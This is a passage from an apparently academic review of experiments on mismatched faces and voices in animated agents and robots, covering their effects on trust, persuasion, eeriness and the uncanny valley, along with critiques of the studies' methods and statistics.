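The human voice scored higher on understanding, evaluation and intention with either face, and none of the three showed an interaction between voice and face. For these outcomes, the maximisation hypothesis was the better guide to choosing a voice. A website whose only available face was Baldi would have done better to use the actor's voice, although that pairing had earned the least trust in the interview.

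The questions about the books are the closest these experiments come to measuring persuasion, and matching the face and voice did not help. Average intention was 4.0 for the matched presenters and 4.3 for the mismatched ones. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of matching is about −0.7 to +0.1 points, so a useful benefit is unlikely. The human voice raised intention by about one point.

Students who heard the human voice were almost equally interested in the books with either face, at 4.7 with the actor's and 4.5 with Baldi's. Poor comprehension might have hidden an effect of matching, because someone who can't follow a review has little reason to want the book, but these students understood the reviews well with both faces.

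The pattern was clearest among women, who disliked the presenter more when the human voice came from Baldi rather than from the actor, but were no less interested in the novels. Their negativity towards the presenter rose from 2.90 to 6.01, while their intention about the books hardly changed, from 4.44 to 4.47, and their rating of the reviews went up slightly.

This is still a weak test of persuasion. A book review informs as much as it persuades, the students risked no money, and nobody asked them beforehand how much they wanted to read the books. The second study also didn't measure trust, so the students may have distrusted the mismatched presenters but considered the books anyway, or they may have felt no particular distrust when the subject was novels rather than guilt. The evidence for a loss of trust therefore comes only from the 80 students in the first study.

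The delay did recur, with students averaging about 5.1 seconds per item for the mismatched presenters and 4.3 for the matched ones, almost exactly as before. A mismatch could evidently slow people's answers without making them less interested in what the presenter described.

Gong and Nass concluded that people generally prefer matched cues, but that clarity matters more when the outcome depends on understanding the words. This interpretation is reasonable, but the two studies differed in more than the difficulty of listening. One asked students to talk about themselves and the other asked them to listen, and the studies measured different outcomes. In the second study, the researchers found no difference between the shortest review and the longest, but even the shortest was long for synthetic speech of that period. A better test would show half the listeners the text of the reviews. If clarity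 explains the results, the advantage of the human voice should shrink for those listeners, and any benefit of matching would be easier to detect.

Understanding was also self-rated, and nobody tested what the students remembered. Men who heard the synthetic voice rated their understanding at about 6.4 and women at about 4.1. The researchers don't explain this large gap, but some of it may be due to dislike of the voice rather than failure to follow it.

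### One actor and one animated head

All these results depend on one actor, one synthetic face and one synthetic voice. Gong and Nass conclude that people put humans and humanlike artificial things in separate categories, and that mixing the categories causes the trouble. But the face and voice in each matched pair also shared a source, since the actor's face and voice belonged to the same man, and Baldi and Festival came from the same toolkit.

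Only the two mismatched versions joined a face to speech from another source. If that left the lips slightly out of step, the fault would look like an effect of the mismatch. The experts noticed no such fault. The researchers did not ask ordinary viewers, because they thought people could not judge the lip movements separately from how human the face and voice were. The actor may also have looked a little stiff while mouthing along to the synthetic voice, which would make the human face less appealing in that version than in the one with the human voice.

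Dubbing the actor with another man's voice would have dealt with much of this. If students trusted him as much as before, the problem would be the machine's voice and not the dubbing. Gong and Nass state, without having tested it, that well-synchronised dubbing between white men of similar age would reveal no inconsistency.

Students in a laboratory may also behave differently from people at home. Tourangeau and colleagues tested for social effects of the interface in a web survey of 3,047 people. Some versions showed a photograph of a male or female researcher and others only a logo, and some used chatty, personal language. Respondents could admit to up to seven embarrassing things, such as having used cocaine or not having voted. They admitted to an average of 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with the man's picture and 3.31 with the woman's, differences that chance could easily explain. The only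 predicted effect the researchers found was on attitudes to gender, which were most feminist with the woman's picture.

The survey used photographs without voices, so its results can't contradict a finding about mismatched faces and voices. But they give a reason not to assume that people would confide in an interviewer at home as they do in a laboratory. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that students who know they are in an experiment may look for whatever the experimenter is varying. Gong and Nass reduced this risk by showing each student only one interviewer, though a synthetic voice coming from a human face is hard to overlook. However, the survey offered little support for the idea that students are more sensitive to an interface than other people are.

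The technology may be the most serious limitation. Baldi and Festival were so plainly artificial that no student mistook either for a person, and Gong and Nass expected artificial faces and voices to range from crude to nearly human. A synthetic voice that most listeners take for a person's should not clash with a human face. It should also be easy to follow, which would remove the problem that decided the second study's result. So neither the loss of trust nor the penalty for a synthetic voice necessarily carries over to better speech.

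Animated films already seemed to be an exception. In *Shrek*, Princess Fiona is a computer-generated character with the recorded voice of Cameron Diaz, a pairing much like Baldi with the actor's voice, and audiences did not seem to mind. Gong and Nass offer three possible reasons. Fiona looks far more human than Baldi. Her exaggerated expressions need a lively voice, which synthesisers of the time couldn't supply. And people watching a film may not examine a character as they would a stranger who wants personal information. If Fiona's looks are the reason, people should trust an agent with a modern animated face and a real person's voice in any setting, but if the reason is how people watch films, they would stop trusting the agent when it asked for personal information, such as what they felt guilty about.

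## Robots with human voices and lifelike characters with synthetic ones: when a mismatch is eerie

Audiences liked Princess Fiona, but other computer-animated characters have put them off. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, note that some viewers find the lifelike heroes of films such as *The Polar Express* soulless or vacant.

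Eeriness is the uneasy feeling that an almost human or oddly assembled figure can cause. People may find an agent eerie and still rely on it, or distrust one that doesn't unsettle them. Experiments on eeriness therefore bear on trust and persuasion only if eeriness is linked to them, and the evidence for that link is weaker than the evidence that some mismatches are eerie.

### The uncanny valley

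In Japan in 1970, Masahiro Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for a robot the more human it looks, but only up to a point. When a robot looks almost human, affinity drops sharply and turns into unease, and it recovers only for something fully human. On a graph the drop forms a dip, which Mori called the uncanny valley. An industrial robot leaves people indifferent and a toy robot charms them, while a prosthetic hand that looks almost real lies near the bottom of the valley. Mori thought movement would deepen the valley, and gave the example of a robot whose smile turns creepy when it forms at half speed.

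Mori based the curve on examples rather than measurements, and it has proved hard to test. In *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) point out that a figure can be more or less human in an almost infinite number of ways, and Mori didn't say which of them mattered. Some of his examples, such as corpses and zombies, would horrify people for reasons that have little to do with how human they look. The vertical axis is also unclear, because Mori's Japanese word for the positive feeling has no exact English equivalent. Translators have tried "familiarity", "likability" and "affinity", so different experiments have measured different things.

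Kätsyri and colleagues found good support for the idea that people feel uneasy when some of a figure's features look human and others look artificial. They found no consistent support for the simpler claim that any figure becomes unsettling as it gets close to human, or for the claim about movement. A later meta-analysis by Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) found large effects, averaging 1.2 standard deviations in experiments that compared distinct figures and 0.94 in those that blended one image into another. The unease therefore seems real, at least for the figures that researchers choose to study, but these averages can't show what causes it.

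### One robot and one person

In *A mismatch in the human realism of face and voice produces an uncanny valley*, Mitchell and colleagues (2011) tested whether a figure seems eerie when its face and voice differ in realism. They showed viewers a robot and a person, each with a synthetic voice and with a human voice, and asked how eerie, warm and human each figure seemed. Viewers rated the robot with the human voice and the person with the synthetic voice eerier than the two matched figures.

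The result for the robot is the more surprising of the two, because a human voice is not eerie in itself. In *The Human Takes It All*, people who heard voices without faces found the more humanlike synthetic ones less eerie and more likeable. By the maximisation hypothesis, replacing a robot's tinny voice with a real person's should make the robot more pleasant.

The experiment used only one robot and one person, a weakness that Higgins, Zibrek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sympathy for the digital*. Perhaps the human voice didn't suit that robot, and another would have done no harm. More viewers would have made the ratings of the same four combinations more precise, but provided no information about other robots. Two figures are also too few to reveal a valley, despite the experiment's title. Kätsyri and colleagues explain that a dip can show up only if an almost human figure is compared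 with both a more artificial and a more human one. The experiment is better read as evidence that a mismatch of face and voice can be eerie.

It also didn't measure trust, which can fall without any unease, as it did among Gong and Nass's male students.

### Doubt, or features that disagree

In the oldest explanation of uncanny figures, Ernst Jentsch suggested in 1906 that people get an eerie feeling when they can't tell whether something is alive or whether it is human. If so, the face that people find hardest to classify should be the eeriest.

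MacDorman and several colleagues prefer another explanation, inconsistent realism, which doesn't require any doubt about whether something is human. Nobody who hears a metal robot speak in a human voice wonders whether it is a person. A shape in a dark room is hard to identify because information is missing. A computer-made face with real eyes gives the viewer plenty of information, but the eyes look more realistic than the rest of the face.

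Some evidence did favour doubt as the explanation. In 2013 Yamada and colleagues blended real, drawn and stuffed-toy faces, and found that people took longest to classify the intermediate ones and liked them least. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay objected that blending two pictures can leave visible faults. One of the blended faces had two noses, which people might dislike without doubting what they were looking at.

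To separate the two explanations, MacDorman and Chattopadhyay used computer models of six people, a dog, a parrot, a car, a camera, a washing machine and a water lily. They aligned a photograph of the original on top of each model and varied the photograph's transparency. This let them move from model to photograph without distortion.

In one series of images, the whole picture changed evenly. In two others, one set of features changed before the rest. In the images of people, the eyes, eyelashes and mouth became real first in one of these two series, and the skin, nose and eyebrows did in the other. Halfway through, the first showed a real person's eyes and mouth in computer-made skin, and the second showed the reverse.

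Testing both mismatches, like testing all four talking faces, helps distinguish a dislike of artificial features from a dislike of inconsistency. If people merely disliked artificial eyes, the face with artificial eyes should be eerier than an even blend, and the face with real eyes should be less eerie. If they dislike inconsistency, both faces should be eerier than the blend.

The 548 participants were American undergraduates, and each saw three to five of the twelve subjects. They first had three seconds to classify each image as real or computer-animated, and then rated its eeriness and warmth.

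In every series, the students found the wholly computer-made image the eeriest and coldest, though they classified it fastest and with the most certainty. For the human faces, it was eerier than the most ambiguous image by between 0.57 and 0.72 standard deviations. This is strong evidence that doubt about how to classify an image is not the main cause of eeriness, at least for still pictures. It also counts against the idea that people dislike a face because it is hard to process, since the eeriest images were the easiest to classify.

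Inconsistent realism made faces eerier, but only slightly. Computer-made eyes and mouth in real skin raised eeriness by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the even blend, and real eyes and mouth in computer-made skin raised it by 0.13. The figures for the two animals were 0.14 and 0.24. For the objects they were at most 0.03, so mismatches such as computer-made headlights on a real Ferrari seem to bother few people. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay also predicted that the effect would grow as the subject became more like a human. This prediction held in only three of six comparisons, and one of the two mismatches disturbed people more in animals than in humans.

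The larger effect of artificial eyes and mouth may mean that real skin leads people to expect real eyes, but not the reverse. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay suggest this is why a dead person's eyes make a face less attractive, while makeup doesn't, even though it makes skin look less real. Gong and Nass's trust ratings show no similar imbalance between faces and voices.

*Familiar faces rendered strange* (Chattopadhyay and MacDorman, 2016) proposes that a mismatch feels eerie, rather than merely odd, because uneven realism makes a face seem unfamiliar however closely it resembles a person, and because its fake look triggers an instinct to avoid threats. Other proposals involve prediction errors in the brain, or a fear of infection that corpse-like eyes might arouse. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay don't present inconsistent realism as a complete explanation, and with effects this small it probably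 isn't one.

The theory also has trouble with the wholly computer-made faces, which were the eeriest of all despite having no deliberate mismatch. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay expected this, reasoning that modellers copy some features better than others and so introduce a mismatch by accident. They may well be right, but the experiment also uses these faces as its consistent starting point. If the same face can count as either consistent or inconsistent, the theory is hard to refute.

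### When matching helps and when it doesn't

The ratings of still faces give little support to the consistency hypothesis as design advice. The wholly computer-made face was eerier than the one that mixed real and computer-made features. By these ratings, a company with a realistic image of someone's skin but only computer-made eyes would be mistaken to make the skin more artificial to match. The mismatch made the face somewhat eerier, but this effect was smaller than the reduction in eeriness from having some real features.

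In Mitchell's experiment, by contrast, the robot was less eerie with the synthetic voice than with the better, human one. The results may differ because of how the matched artificial versions looked. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's models were visibly flawed copies of real people, whereas a robot doesn't have to be a copy of anyone. Mori placed toy robots before the valley, and a plainly mechanical figure with a plainly mechanical voice may belong there too. If so, making the more human cue as artificial as the other should work when a designer can choose an openly artificial character, but not when the result would be a poor imitation of a person. A direct test would cross several voices with a real face, an imperfect copy of it and a cartoon.

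MacDorman co-wrote the Mitchell study, both experiments on uneven faces, and the meta-analysis. Kätsyri and colleagues independently reached a similar view of mismatches, which is some reassurance, although some of the work they reviewed came from the same group.

### Faces that move at the wrong moment

Cues can also be mismatched in timing. A smile that reaches the mouth well before the eyes looks wrong, even though both movements are real parts of a smile.

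In *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions* (2023), Diel, Sato and colleagues asked 64 Japanese volunteers to rate 1.25-second clips of faces becoming angry or happy. The faces were human, computer-generated, or that of Nikola, an android with a child's face and 35 air-powered actuators under its skin. In some clips, the upper right of the face moved a quarter of a second late and the upper left half a second late. In others, the researchers doubled both delays, a severe disruption in such short clips.

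Bad timing made happy and angry expressions more uncanny on the human and android faces, but only happy expressions on the computer-generated faces. These effects were often substantial. The happy android became more uncanny by 0.87 standard deviations with a delay of a quarter of a second and by 0.67 with a longer delay. Lengthening the delay did not make the happy faces any more uncanny.

Diel and colleagues think that people perceive a moving expression as a single pattern and quickly notice when part of it is out of place. To test this, they also showed the clips upside down, which makes it harder to take in a face as a whole. This removed the effect of bad timing for the angry human and the happy android, but not for the happy human or the angry android, so support for their explanation is inconsistent. The study also used only one version of each expression for each kind of face, and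 the article's text and tables disagree about which delays mattered for the angry human.

The result for human faces is still evidence against doubt about whether a face is human as the explanation, because a badly timed human face isn't hard to recognise as human. Inconsistent realism doesn't explain the result well either, since every part of the face was equally real. A broader explanation that covers both cases is that people are sensitive to any departure from how faces normally look and move, especially in realistic faces. If so, a human face with a synthetic voice would be eerie because it is abnormal, whether or not anyone thinks of the voice as a machine's.

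This matters for experiments that dub a new voice onto a face. These clips showed expressions rather than speech, but if delayed eyebrow movements are uncanny, delayed lip movements may be too. People may also notice smaller faults in a highly realistic character.

### A lifelike woman with an unnatural voice

By the early 2020s, developers could make characters far more realistic than Gong and Nass's Baldi, but the voice was often the weaker part. Higgins and colleagues tested this mismatch twice, first in virtual reality and then on a screen. The character was a young woman who spoke in a friendly, unfriendly or sad way. An actor supplied her voice and movements.

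The first experiment took place in a public science gallery. Visitors put on a headset and found themselves in a living room, standing close to the woman, who looked them in the eye and began to talk. Half heard the actor's own voice. The others heard a version that the researchers had made to sound artificial, using software to remove the breaths, flatten the pitch, slow the speech and add a cartoonish quality. The analysis included 229 of the 375 volunteers, all adults who had answered enough of the questions, with about 38 for each combination of voice and scene.

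The alteration worked, as visitors rated the artificial voice only 2.3 out of 7 for naturalness, but it had almost no effect on how they felt about the woman. They found her no eerier and no less appealing, and the voice did not reduce social presence, the sense of being in the company of another person. Only their concern changed. With the altered voice, they were especially unconcerned by the friendly woman, while the sad and unfriendly ones still worried them. The researchers had expected the voice to make visitors less concerned about a woman in distress, but they found no sign of this.

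Even the finding about concern may be due to chance. The researchers analysed 13 measures, and most of them could show an effect of voice either overall or in a particular scene, which makes about 25 tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would be roughly a one in four chance of at least one result this strong.

The mismatch may have been too small. Visitors rated the realism of the woman's appearance at only 3.76 out of 7, so she may not have looked human enough for the voice to clash. The altered voice also kept much of the actor's expression. To address both points in the second experiment, Higgins and colleagues rebuilt the character with MetaHuman, a newer tool from Epic Games that produces much more detailed faces, and added a third voice from IBM Watson, a commercial text-to-speech program. The most detailed version of the face ran only on a screen.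 Sixty people watched the three scenes online, 20 for each voice.

| Measure | Virtual reality: altered voice | Screen: altered and text-to-speech voices |
|---|---|---|
| Social presence | No effect | Lower with text-to-speech than with the altered voice |
| Appeal | No effect | Lower with text-to-speech than with the natural voice |
| Eeriness | No effect | No effect |
| Concern | Depended on the scene | No effect |
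| Empathy | Not measured | No effect |

The on-screen woman's appeal fell from 3.95 out of 7 with her natural voice to 2.98 with text-to-speech. People also found her less exciting and her behaviour less realistic. But the synthetic voice didn't make her significantly eerier, and people felt as much empathy for her with either voice. Her words affected eeriness more than her voice did, since people found her eeriest when she was unfriendly.

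Higgins and colleagues regard the loss of appeal as support for the idea that mismatches cause the uncanny valley, but their experiment can't really show that. It used only one face and had no condition in which the artificial voice matched it, so a dislike of flat computer speech would have produced the same ratings. The loss of appeal is a main effect of voice, like the one Stern and colleagues found.

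The ratings of how well each voice suited the face make a mismatch even less likely as the cause. People gave the altered voice the lowest score for fit, 3.68 out of 7, although the researchers had chosen text-to-speech to clash more strongly. If poor fit were the cause, the altered voice should have had the worst effect, but text-to-speech was the one that made the woman less appealing and less present. Text-to-speech was also the least expressive of the three voices, which seems a better explanation. The lips may also have been less accurate with that voice, because the facial movements came from the actor's own performance and the researchers had to fit the text-to-speech clips to them by hand.

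The altered voice was closer to a human voice than text-to-speech was, but people thought it suited her less. Higgins and colleagues suggest that a nearly natural voice leaves people unsure what kind of interaction they are having, while an obviously artificial one doesn't. Do, McMahan and Wisniewski (2022), in *A New Uncanny Valley?*, raised a similar possibility about more advanced synthetic speech. But each voice had only 20 listeners, and the difference could also be a peculiarity of one piece of software.

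The two experiments by Higgins and colleagues don't show whether virtual reality makes people more tolerant of an odd voice, because the experiments differed in the face, camera angle, voices and kind of participant as well as the display. Mal and colleagues (2024) saw signs of an uncanny valley with virtual humans under low immersion but not under high immersion, which would be consistent with greater tolerance in virtual reality.

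Higgins and colleagues advise companies that already have a photorealistic character to use a natural voice where possible. Ferstl and colleagues likewise favoured the best available voice, even when it created a mismatch. Where the voice has to be synthetic, Higgins and colleagues think the character could still be useful for therapy or for training doctors, because people's empathy didn't fall. The evidence for this is limited, because only 60 people took part, and they watched videos and could not reply. The experiments also included no question about whether people trusted the woman, and she wasn't trying to persuade them of anything.

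### Is an eerie agent less trusted?

There is some direct evidence that people who find an agent eerie trust it less. In one experiment, a robot helped people take their blood pressure while its screen displayed a humanlike face, a silver face or no face. People found the silver face the eeriest and liked the humanlike one best. Those who found the humanlike face eerier also tended to think the robot less sociable and less trustworthy. This is only a correlation, and the eeriness may not have caused the distrust, since people who disliked the robot may have rated it badly on every question.

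Kim, Schmitt and Thalmann (2019), in *Eliza in the uncanny valley*, varied how humanlike a consumer robot was. In four experiments, people found the more humanlike robot warmer but liked it less, which the researchers attribute to uncanniness. Judgements of the robot's competence hardly fell. This matters for trust because people rely on an adviser partly for its competence, and a robot they find eerie may still seem competent.

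Greater realism can also increase trust. At a computer graphics conference, an audience watched a live interview with a photorealistic avatar and a cartoon one, both controlled by people. The audience preferred the photorealistic avatar and rated it more trustworthy, and those who watched through virtual reality headsets felt even more affinity for it. This suggests that near-human faces don't always seem uncanny and lose trust as a result.

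This doesn't count against matching, however. If both avatars spoke with their controllers' real voices, the photorealistic face was the one that matched, and the result would fit the consistency hypothesis as well as the maximisation hypothesis. The same person also controlled the photorealistic avatar throughout, while several people took turns with the cartoon, so the audience may have been responding to a better performer. Visitors to a graphics conference also have more reason than most people to admire a lifelike face.

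The evidence linking eeriness to lower trust is therefore mixed. People who feel uneasy about a given robot tend to trust it less, but across different agents, greater realism doesn't reliably go with lower trust, because realism has benefits of its own and a good enough copy may not be eerie at all.

### Does it persuade less?

Stein and Ohler (2018), in *Uncanny...But Convincing?*, studied inconsistency between a virtual agent's facial proportions and the realism of its voice. The inconsistency made the agent less credible and less attractive, but no less persuasive.

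This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the same mismatch affected one outcome and not the other. It agrees with Gong and Nass's second study, in which women disliked a mismatched presenter but were just as interested in the novels. Unnatural proportions are a different fault from a plainly synthetic face, so the two studies suggest that more than one kind of mismatch can lower people's opinion of a speaker without making them less likely to accept its message.

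An agent could become less credible without becoming less persuasive. People may judge an argument on its merits, particularly if it is easy to follow and they have no reason to suspect the speaker of lying. They may think the agent odd without thinking it wrong, much as Kim and colleagues' participants disliked a robot whose competence they didn't question. An odd-looking speaker might even hold their attention for longer. In any of these cases, the agent's credibility should matter more when people can't check the claim themselves. A warning about an unfamiliar medicine would therefore be a harder test than an argument that gives all its reasons.

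Failing to detect a loss of persuasion doesn't show that there is none, because a small loss could be missed. If people already agree with the message, as many did in Parmar and colleagues' study of a health counsellor, there is also little influence for a mismatch to reduce.

*The doctor's digital double* (2018) starts from the concern that a computer-animated doctor could seem eerie, lose credibility and leave patients less willing to follow advice. In the experiment, animation made people more willing to follow the doctor's advice, as did warmth and competence. An animated doctor can therefore be more persuasive despite the risk of seeming eerie. The study doesn't show that a mismatch is harmless, because it didn't compare matched and mismatched faces and voices. People who intend to take a medicine may also fail to take it every day.

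## A face that contradicts the spoken feedback: an energy adviser

Most of the experiments described so far recorded what people thought of an agent or what they said they would do. Ruijten, Midden and Ham (2016), at Eindhoven University of Technology, also recorded what people did. In their main experiment, an animated adviser called Kim praised or criticised how people heated a simulated house, and for half of them Kim's face contradicted the spoken feedback. According to the paper's abstract, matching cues made the agent more persuasive. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that matching cues are easier to read.

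### Angry faces that look away

Before testing persuasion, the researchers checked whether a mismatch makes an agent's emotions harder to recognise. They used gaze direction, which normally varies with emotion. People look straight at someone they are confronting in anger, but tend to look away when sadness makes them withdraw. In 2003 Adams and Kleck found that people recognised anger and joy faster on a human face that looked at them, and fear and sadness faster on one that looked aside.

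Ruijten, Midden and Ham repeated the test with computer-generated faces, four male and four female. Forty participants saw 128 still pictures and pressed one key for anger and another for sadness, as quickly and accurately as they could. They took 1,004 milliseconds on average when the gaze matched the expression and 1,042 when it didn't. They averaged 4.74 errors over the 64 matching pictures and 6.38 over the 64 mismatched ones.

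Chance is unlikely to explain either difference, but both come almost entirely from the angry faces. The researchers point this out themselves, and the averages they give imply roughly these figures for the four combinations:

| | Looking at the viewer | Looking away |
|---|---|---|
| Angry face | 1,030 ms, 2.4 errors | 1,115 ms, 4.0 errors |
| Sad face | 970 ms, 2.4 errors | 980 ms, 2.3 errors |

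An angry face took longer to recognise when it looked away, and people made about two-thirds more errors. A sad face was no harder to recognise when it looked straight at them. The researchers suggest that people already recognised sad faces so quickly that a matching gaze couldn't make recognition faster. That may be right, but only one mismatch in the experiment made recognition harder.

Participants also rated how intense, realistic and human the expressions looked. The researchers averaged these ratings into a human-likeness score, which was 4.52 out of 7 for matching cues and 3.88 for mismatched ones. Gaze had no significant overall effect on the score, so matching must have helped the sad faces about as much as the angry ones. The scores are better evidence than the recognition times that matching helps in general, although they include intensity, and an intense expression doesn't necessarily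 look human. None of the three questions was about trust.

### Praise from an angry face

In the second experiment, 70 people, mostly in their early twenties, used a simulated thermostat on a screen. In each of ten scenarios, such as an evening at home with 6°C outside, they set the temperature of six rooms. Whenever they moved to another room, Kim commented aloud on their energy use, with remarks ranging from "Your setting of the thermostat is fantastic!" to "Your total energy use is terrible!"

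Kim's words always reflected the person's actual energy use. For 35 people, Kim looked happy when praising and angry when criticising. For the other 35, the expressions were reversed. Kim looked straight at everyone, because a direct gaze fits both happiness and anger.

Both groups therefore saw both expressions and heard both kinds of remark, and only the pairing differed. This mostly rules out a general dislike of Kim's angry face as an explanation. Some doubt remains because someone who earned mostly praise would have seen mostly smiles in the matching group and mostly scowls in the mismatched group.

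After the third, sixth and tenth scenarios, participants recalled how positive Kim's feedback had been overall and how happy or angry Kim had looked. Those who had seen matching cues were more accurate on both questions, by about 0.5 standard deviations for the feedback and 0.9 for the facial expression. A third question, about the word Kim had used, produced no usable data because of a program error.

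The matching group may have answered better about Kim's face without remembering it better. Participants who ignored the face but remembered hearing praise could have guessed that Kim looked happy, which would be right in the matching group and wrong in the other. The question about the overall feedback has a similar problem. It isn't obvious how positive "fantastic" is when Kim says it with an angry face, so some answers that seemed confused may have been reasonable.

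### How much energy did matching save?

The researchers measured persuasion by how much energy a person's settings used at the end of each scenario. They converted this to a scale of energy saved, in units of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the settings varied. The matching group averaged 0.38 and the mismatched group 0.28.

A difference of 0.10 units is very small. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen setting from the matching group would save more energy than one from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The study's reported effect size, ω², was .002, so whether Kim's face matched the words accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in energy use.

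The difference was also not statistically significant by the usual standard, a p-value below .05. The reported value was .06 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. If matching had no effect, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur about 6% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts differences that favor a mismatch, would give about .11. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures is roughly −0.02 to +0.22 units, so the data are compatible with no effect or a modest one.

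Even that interval may be too narrow. The analysis, as the researchers describe it, allowed for differences between heating scenarios but not between people. It treated about 700 settings from 70 participants as nearly independent, but someone who likes a warm bedroom will probably want one in every scenario. If two settings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true margin of error would be almost twice as wide, and the one-sided p-value would be about .2. The actual correlation could be lower or higher.

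The body of the paper is more cautious than its abstract, describing the result as marginally significant and the effect on behaviour as "quite limited". People who saw Kim's face match the spoken feedback saved slightly more energy, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no group without Kim, so it can't show how much energy the advice itself saved. Participants also didn't have to pay a bill or sit in a cold room.

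### Why the face may not have mattered much

Ruijten, Midden and Ham suggest that participants relied on Kim's speech, which was always accurate and hard to ignore. The face added nothing to the words, so someone who noticed that the face was unreliable could disregard it and still know whether to turn the heating down. The researchers propose reversing this, so that the face is always accurate and the speech is sometimes wrong. If they are right, the mismatch should then do more damage.

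Their explanation fits the results of Gong and Nass's book-review study, where clear speech mattered more to people's interest in a novel than a matching face did. It would also explain why Stein and Ohler's mismatched agent could lose credibility without becoming less persuasive. But the task may have been too insensitive to detect an effect. In earlier work by Midden and Ham, criticism led people to save more energy than praise did, and this experiment didn't reproduce that difference either.

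Another possibility is that participants understood the mismatch as part of the message. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026), in *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, deliberately gave an animated woman expressions that contradicted her words. In one scene, a colleague sends a report ten minutes before the deadline and she replies, "Got it, thanks. Just in time." In another, she tells her son, "We need to work on these grades." A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose her facial expressions, gaze and head movements. It usually chose expressions that matched her words when it was given only the words, but it chose a mismatch in 16 of 18 scenes when it was also given the conversation and a description of the situation.

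Viewers generally found a meaning in these mismatches. In a group of 39, some described the thanks with an angry expression as sarcastic or contemptuous. A warm expression softened the mother's criticism, and people rated even her words as more positive (3.05 out of 5, compared with 2.36 when she looked angry). Another 57 people rated how well descriptions such as "sarcastic or teasing" fitted the videos. The sarcasm rating rose from 1.98 with the matching expression to 2.99 with the mismatched one. That is about the midpoint of the scale, so many viewers were evidently still unsure, but they had not been told the situation.

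If Kim's listeners reacted in the same way, the two halves of the mismatched condition may have had opposite effects. Angry praise could sound sarcastic and prompt someone to turn the heating down further, while smiling criticism could sound too mild to act on. Averaging the two might leave almost no difference. Researchers could test this conjecture by comparing what people did immediately after each kind of remark.

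Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella measured neither trust nor persuasion, and their experiments with viewers tested each kind of mismatch in only one scene. Their software couldn't vary the tone of voice. They warn that a company or a political campaign could use such expressions to fake sincerity, or to make an agent seem to reveal a hidden feeling.

### A smile in the face but not the voice

A much larger experiment also found little effect on people's decisions, although a mismatched speaker earned the most trust. In *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence*, Torre, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested a realistic male character on 597 visitors to a museum in Dublin. An actor recorded the character's lines with a smile and with a neutral expression. The researchers paired each face with each voice, and each visitor met one of the four versions.

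Visitors ranked six objects, such as a rope and a life raft, in a moon-crash version of the desert survival exercise that Isbister and Nass had used. The character always disagreed with the visitor's first ranking on exactly 10 of the 15 pairs of objects. The researchers counted the disagreements that remained at the end, so a lower number meant the character had more influence.

The combination of face and voice made no detectable difference to this number. The researchers then looked at four positions in the ranking separately and found one relevant difference. Visitors moved the object they had put first further down when the character had a smiling face and a neutral voice than when both were smiling. Because the researchers looked for this only after finding no overall effect, the result needs to be tested in a new study.

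The trust ratings varied more. Visitors rated the character with a smiling face and neutral voice as more trustworthy than both the one with a smiling face and voice and the one with a neutral face and smiling voice. It also scored higher than the wholly neutral character, though that difference fell just short of significance. The other mismatched version had no advantage, so visitors weren't responding well to mismatches in general.

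Torre and colleagues think the smile and sober voice suited the situation. A man who smiles and sounds cheerful while discussing someone's possible death may seem to be mocking them, and a wholly neutral one may seem not to care. A smile with a sober voice falls between the two. When other visitors saw the character's face and read his lines as text, they followed him more when his face was neutral than when he smiled, which suggests that smiling carried a risk in this story.

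The mismatch was also mild, since a smile and a neutral tone don't contradict each other the way praise and a scowl do, and people may not have noticed any conflict. In an online test with 98 people, a smiling voice made the character seem more positive when his face wasn't visible. When it was visible, only a smiling face had that effect, and the voice affected only how excited he seemed.

The researchers dubbed all four versions, including the matched ones, with sound from a different take, so slightly imperfect lip movements were equally likely in each. This makes the experiment easier to interpret than some earlier ones, such as Gong and Nass's interviews, where the versions differed in this respect.

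The results also suggest why a difference in trust might not affect decisions. Visitors who rated the character one point higher for trustworthiness, on a five-point scale, had about 0.27 fewer disagreements, though this link was not quite significant. If trust did have an effect of this size, raising it by half a point would change the order of about one pair of objects for every seven visitors. The link was more than twice as strong for knowledge and for intelligence, so visitors deciding what to carry across the moon apparently cared more about whether the adviser knew what he was talking about.

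### How people combine a warm face and a worried voice

In the moon experiment, the face determined how positive the character seemed, but this isn't a general rule. Torre and colleagues describe experiments by Mower and colleagues that paired an animated face with a real actress's voice. When the two expressed different emotions, viewers relied mainly on the voice, perhaps because the animated face was much less expressive. With photographs and recordings of real people, viewers usually got more information from the face. People seem to rely on the clearer cue, so improving an agent's face could change whether they believe its face or its voice when the two conflict.

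Sometimes neither the face nor the voice alone determines the viewer's impression. In *Psychological responses to simulated displays*, Creed and Beale (2008) showed 68 people animations with mismatched expressions, such as a happy face with a concerned voice. The mismatched animations seemed warmer, happier and more engaging when either the face or the voice was happy or warm than when it was neutral or concerned. Creed and Beale see this as support for cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people find inconsistency uncomfortable and try to resolve it. They think viewers tried to reconcile the two cues and ended up with a confused impression.

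Another explanation could also fit the ratings. As with Neff and colleagues' gesturing woman, people may simply have added the cues together, so that a happy face made an animation seem warmer whatever the voice.

### A cheerful voice for bad news

Tone of voice can conflict with words even when there is no face. In a 2001 experiment by Nass and colleagues, people listened to two news stories, two film descriptions and two health stories, read in a happy or sad voice that either matched or contradicted the content. Some people heard recorded human speech and others heard synthetic speech.

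With either kind of speech, a happy voice made the content seem happier and a sad voice made it seem less happy. Listeners liked the content more when the voice matched it, but they found the information more credible when the voice didn't match. The credibility result contradicts the expectation that any mismatch makes a speaker less believable. It also differs from the finding on Nass and Lee's auction site, where a voice whose personality suited the words gained trust.

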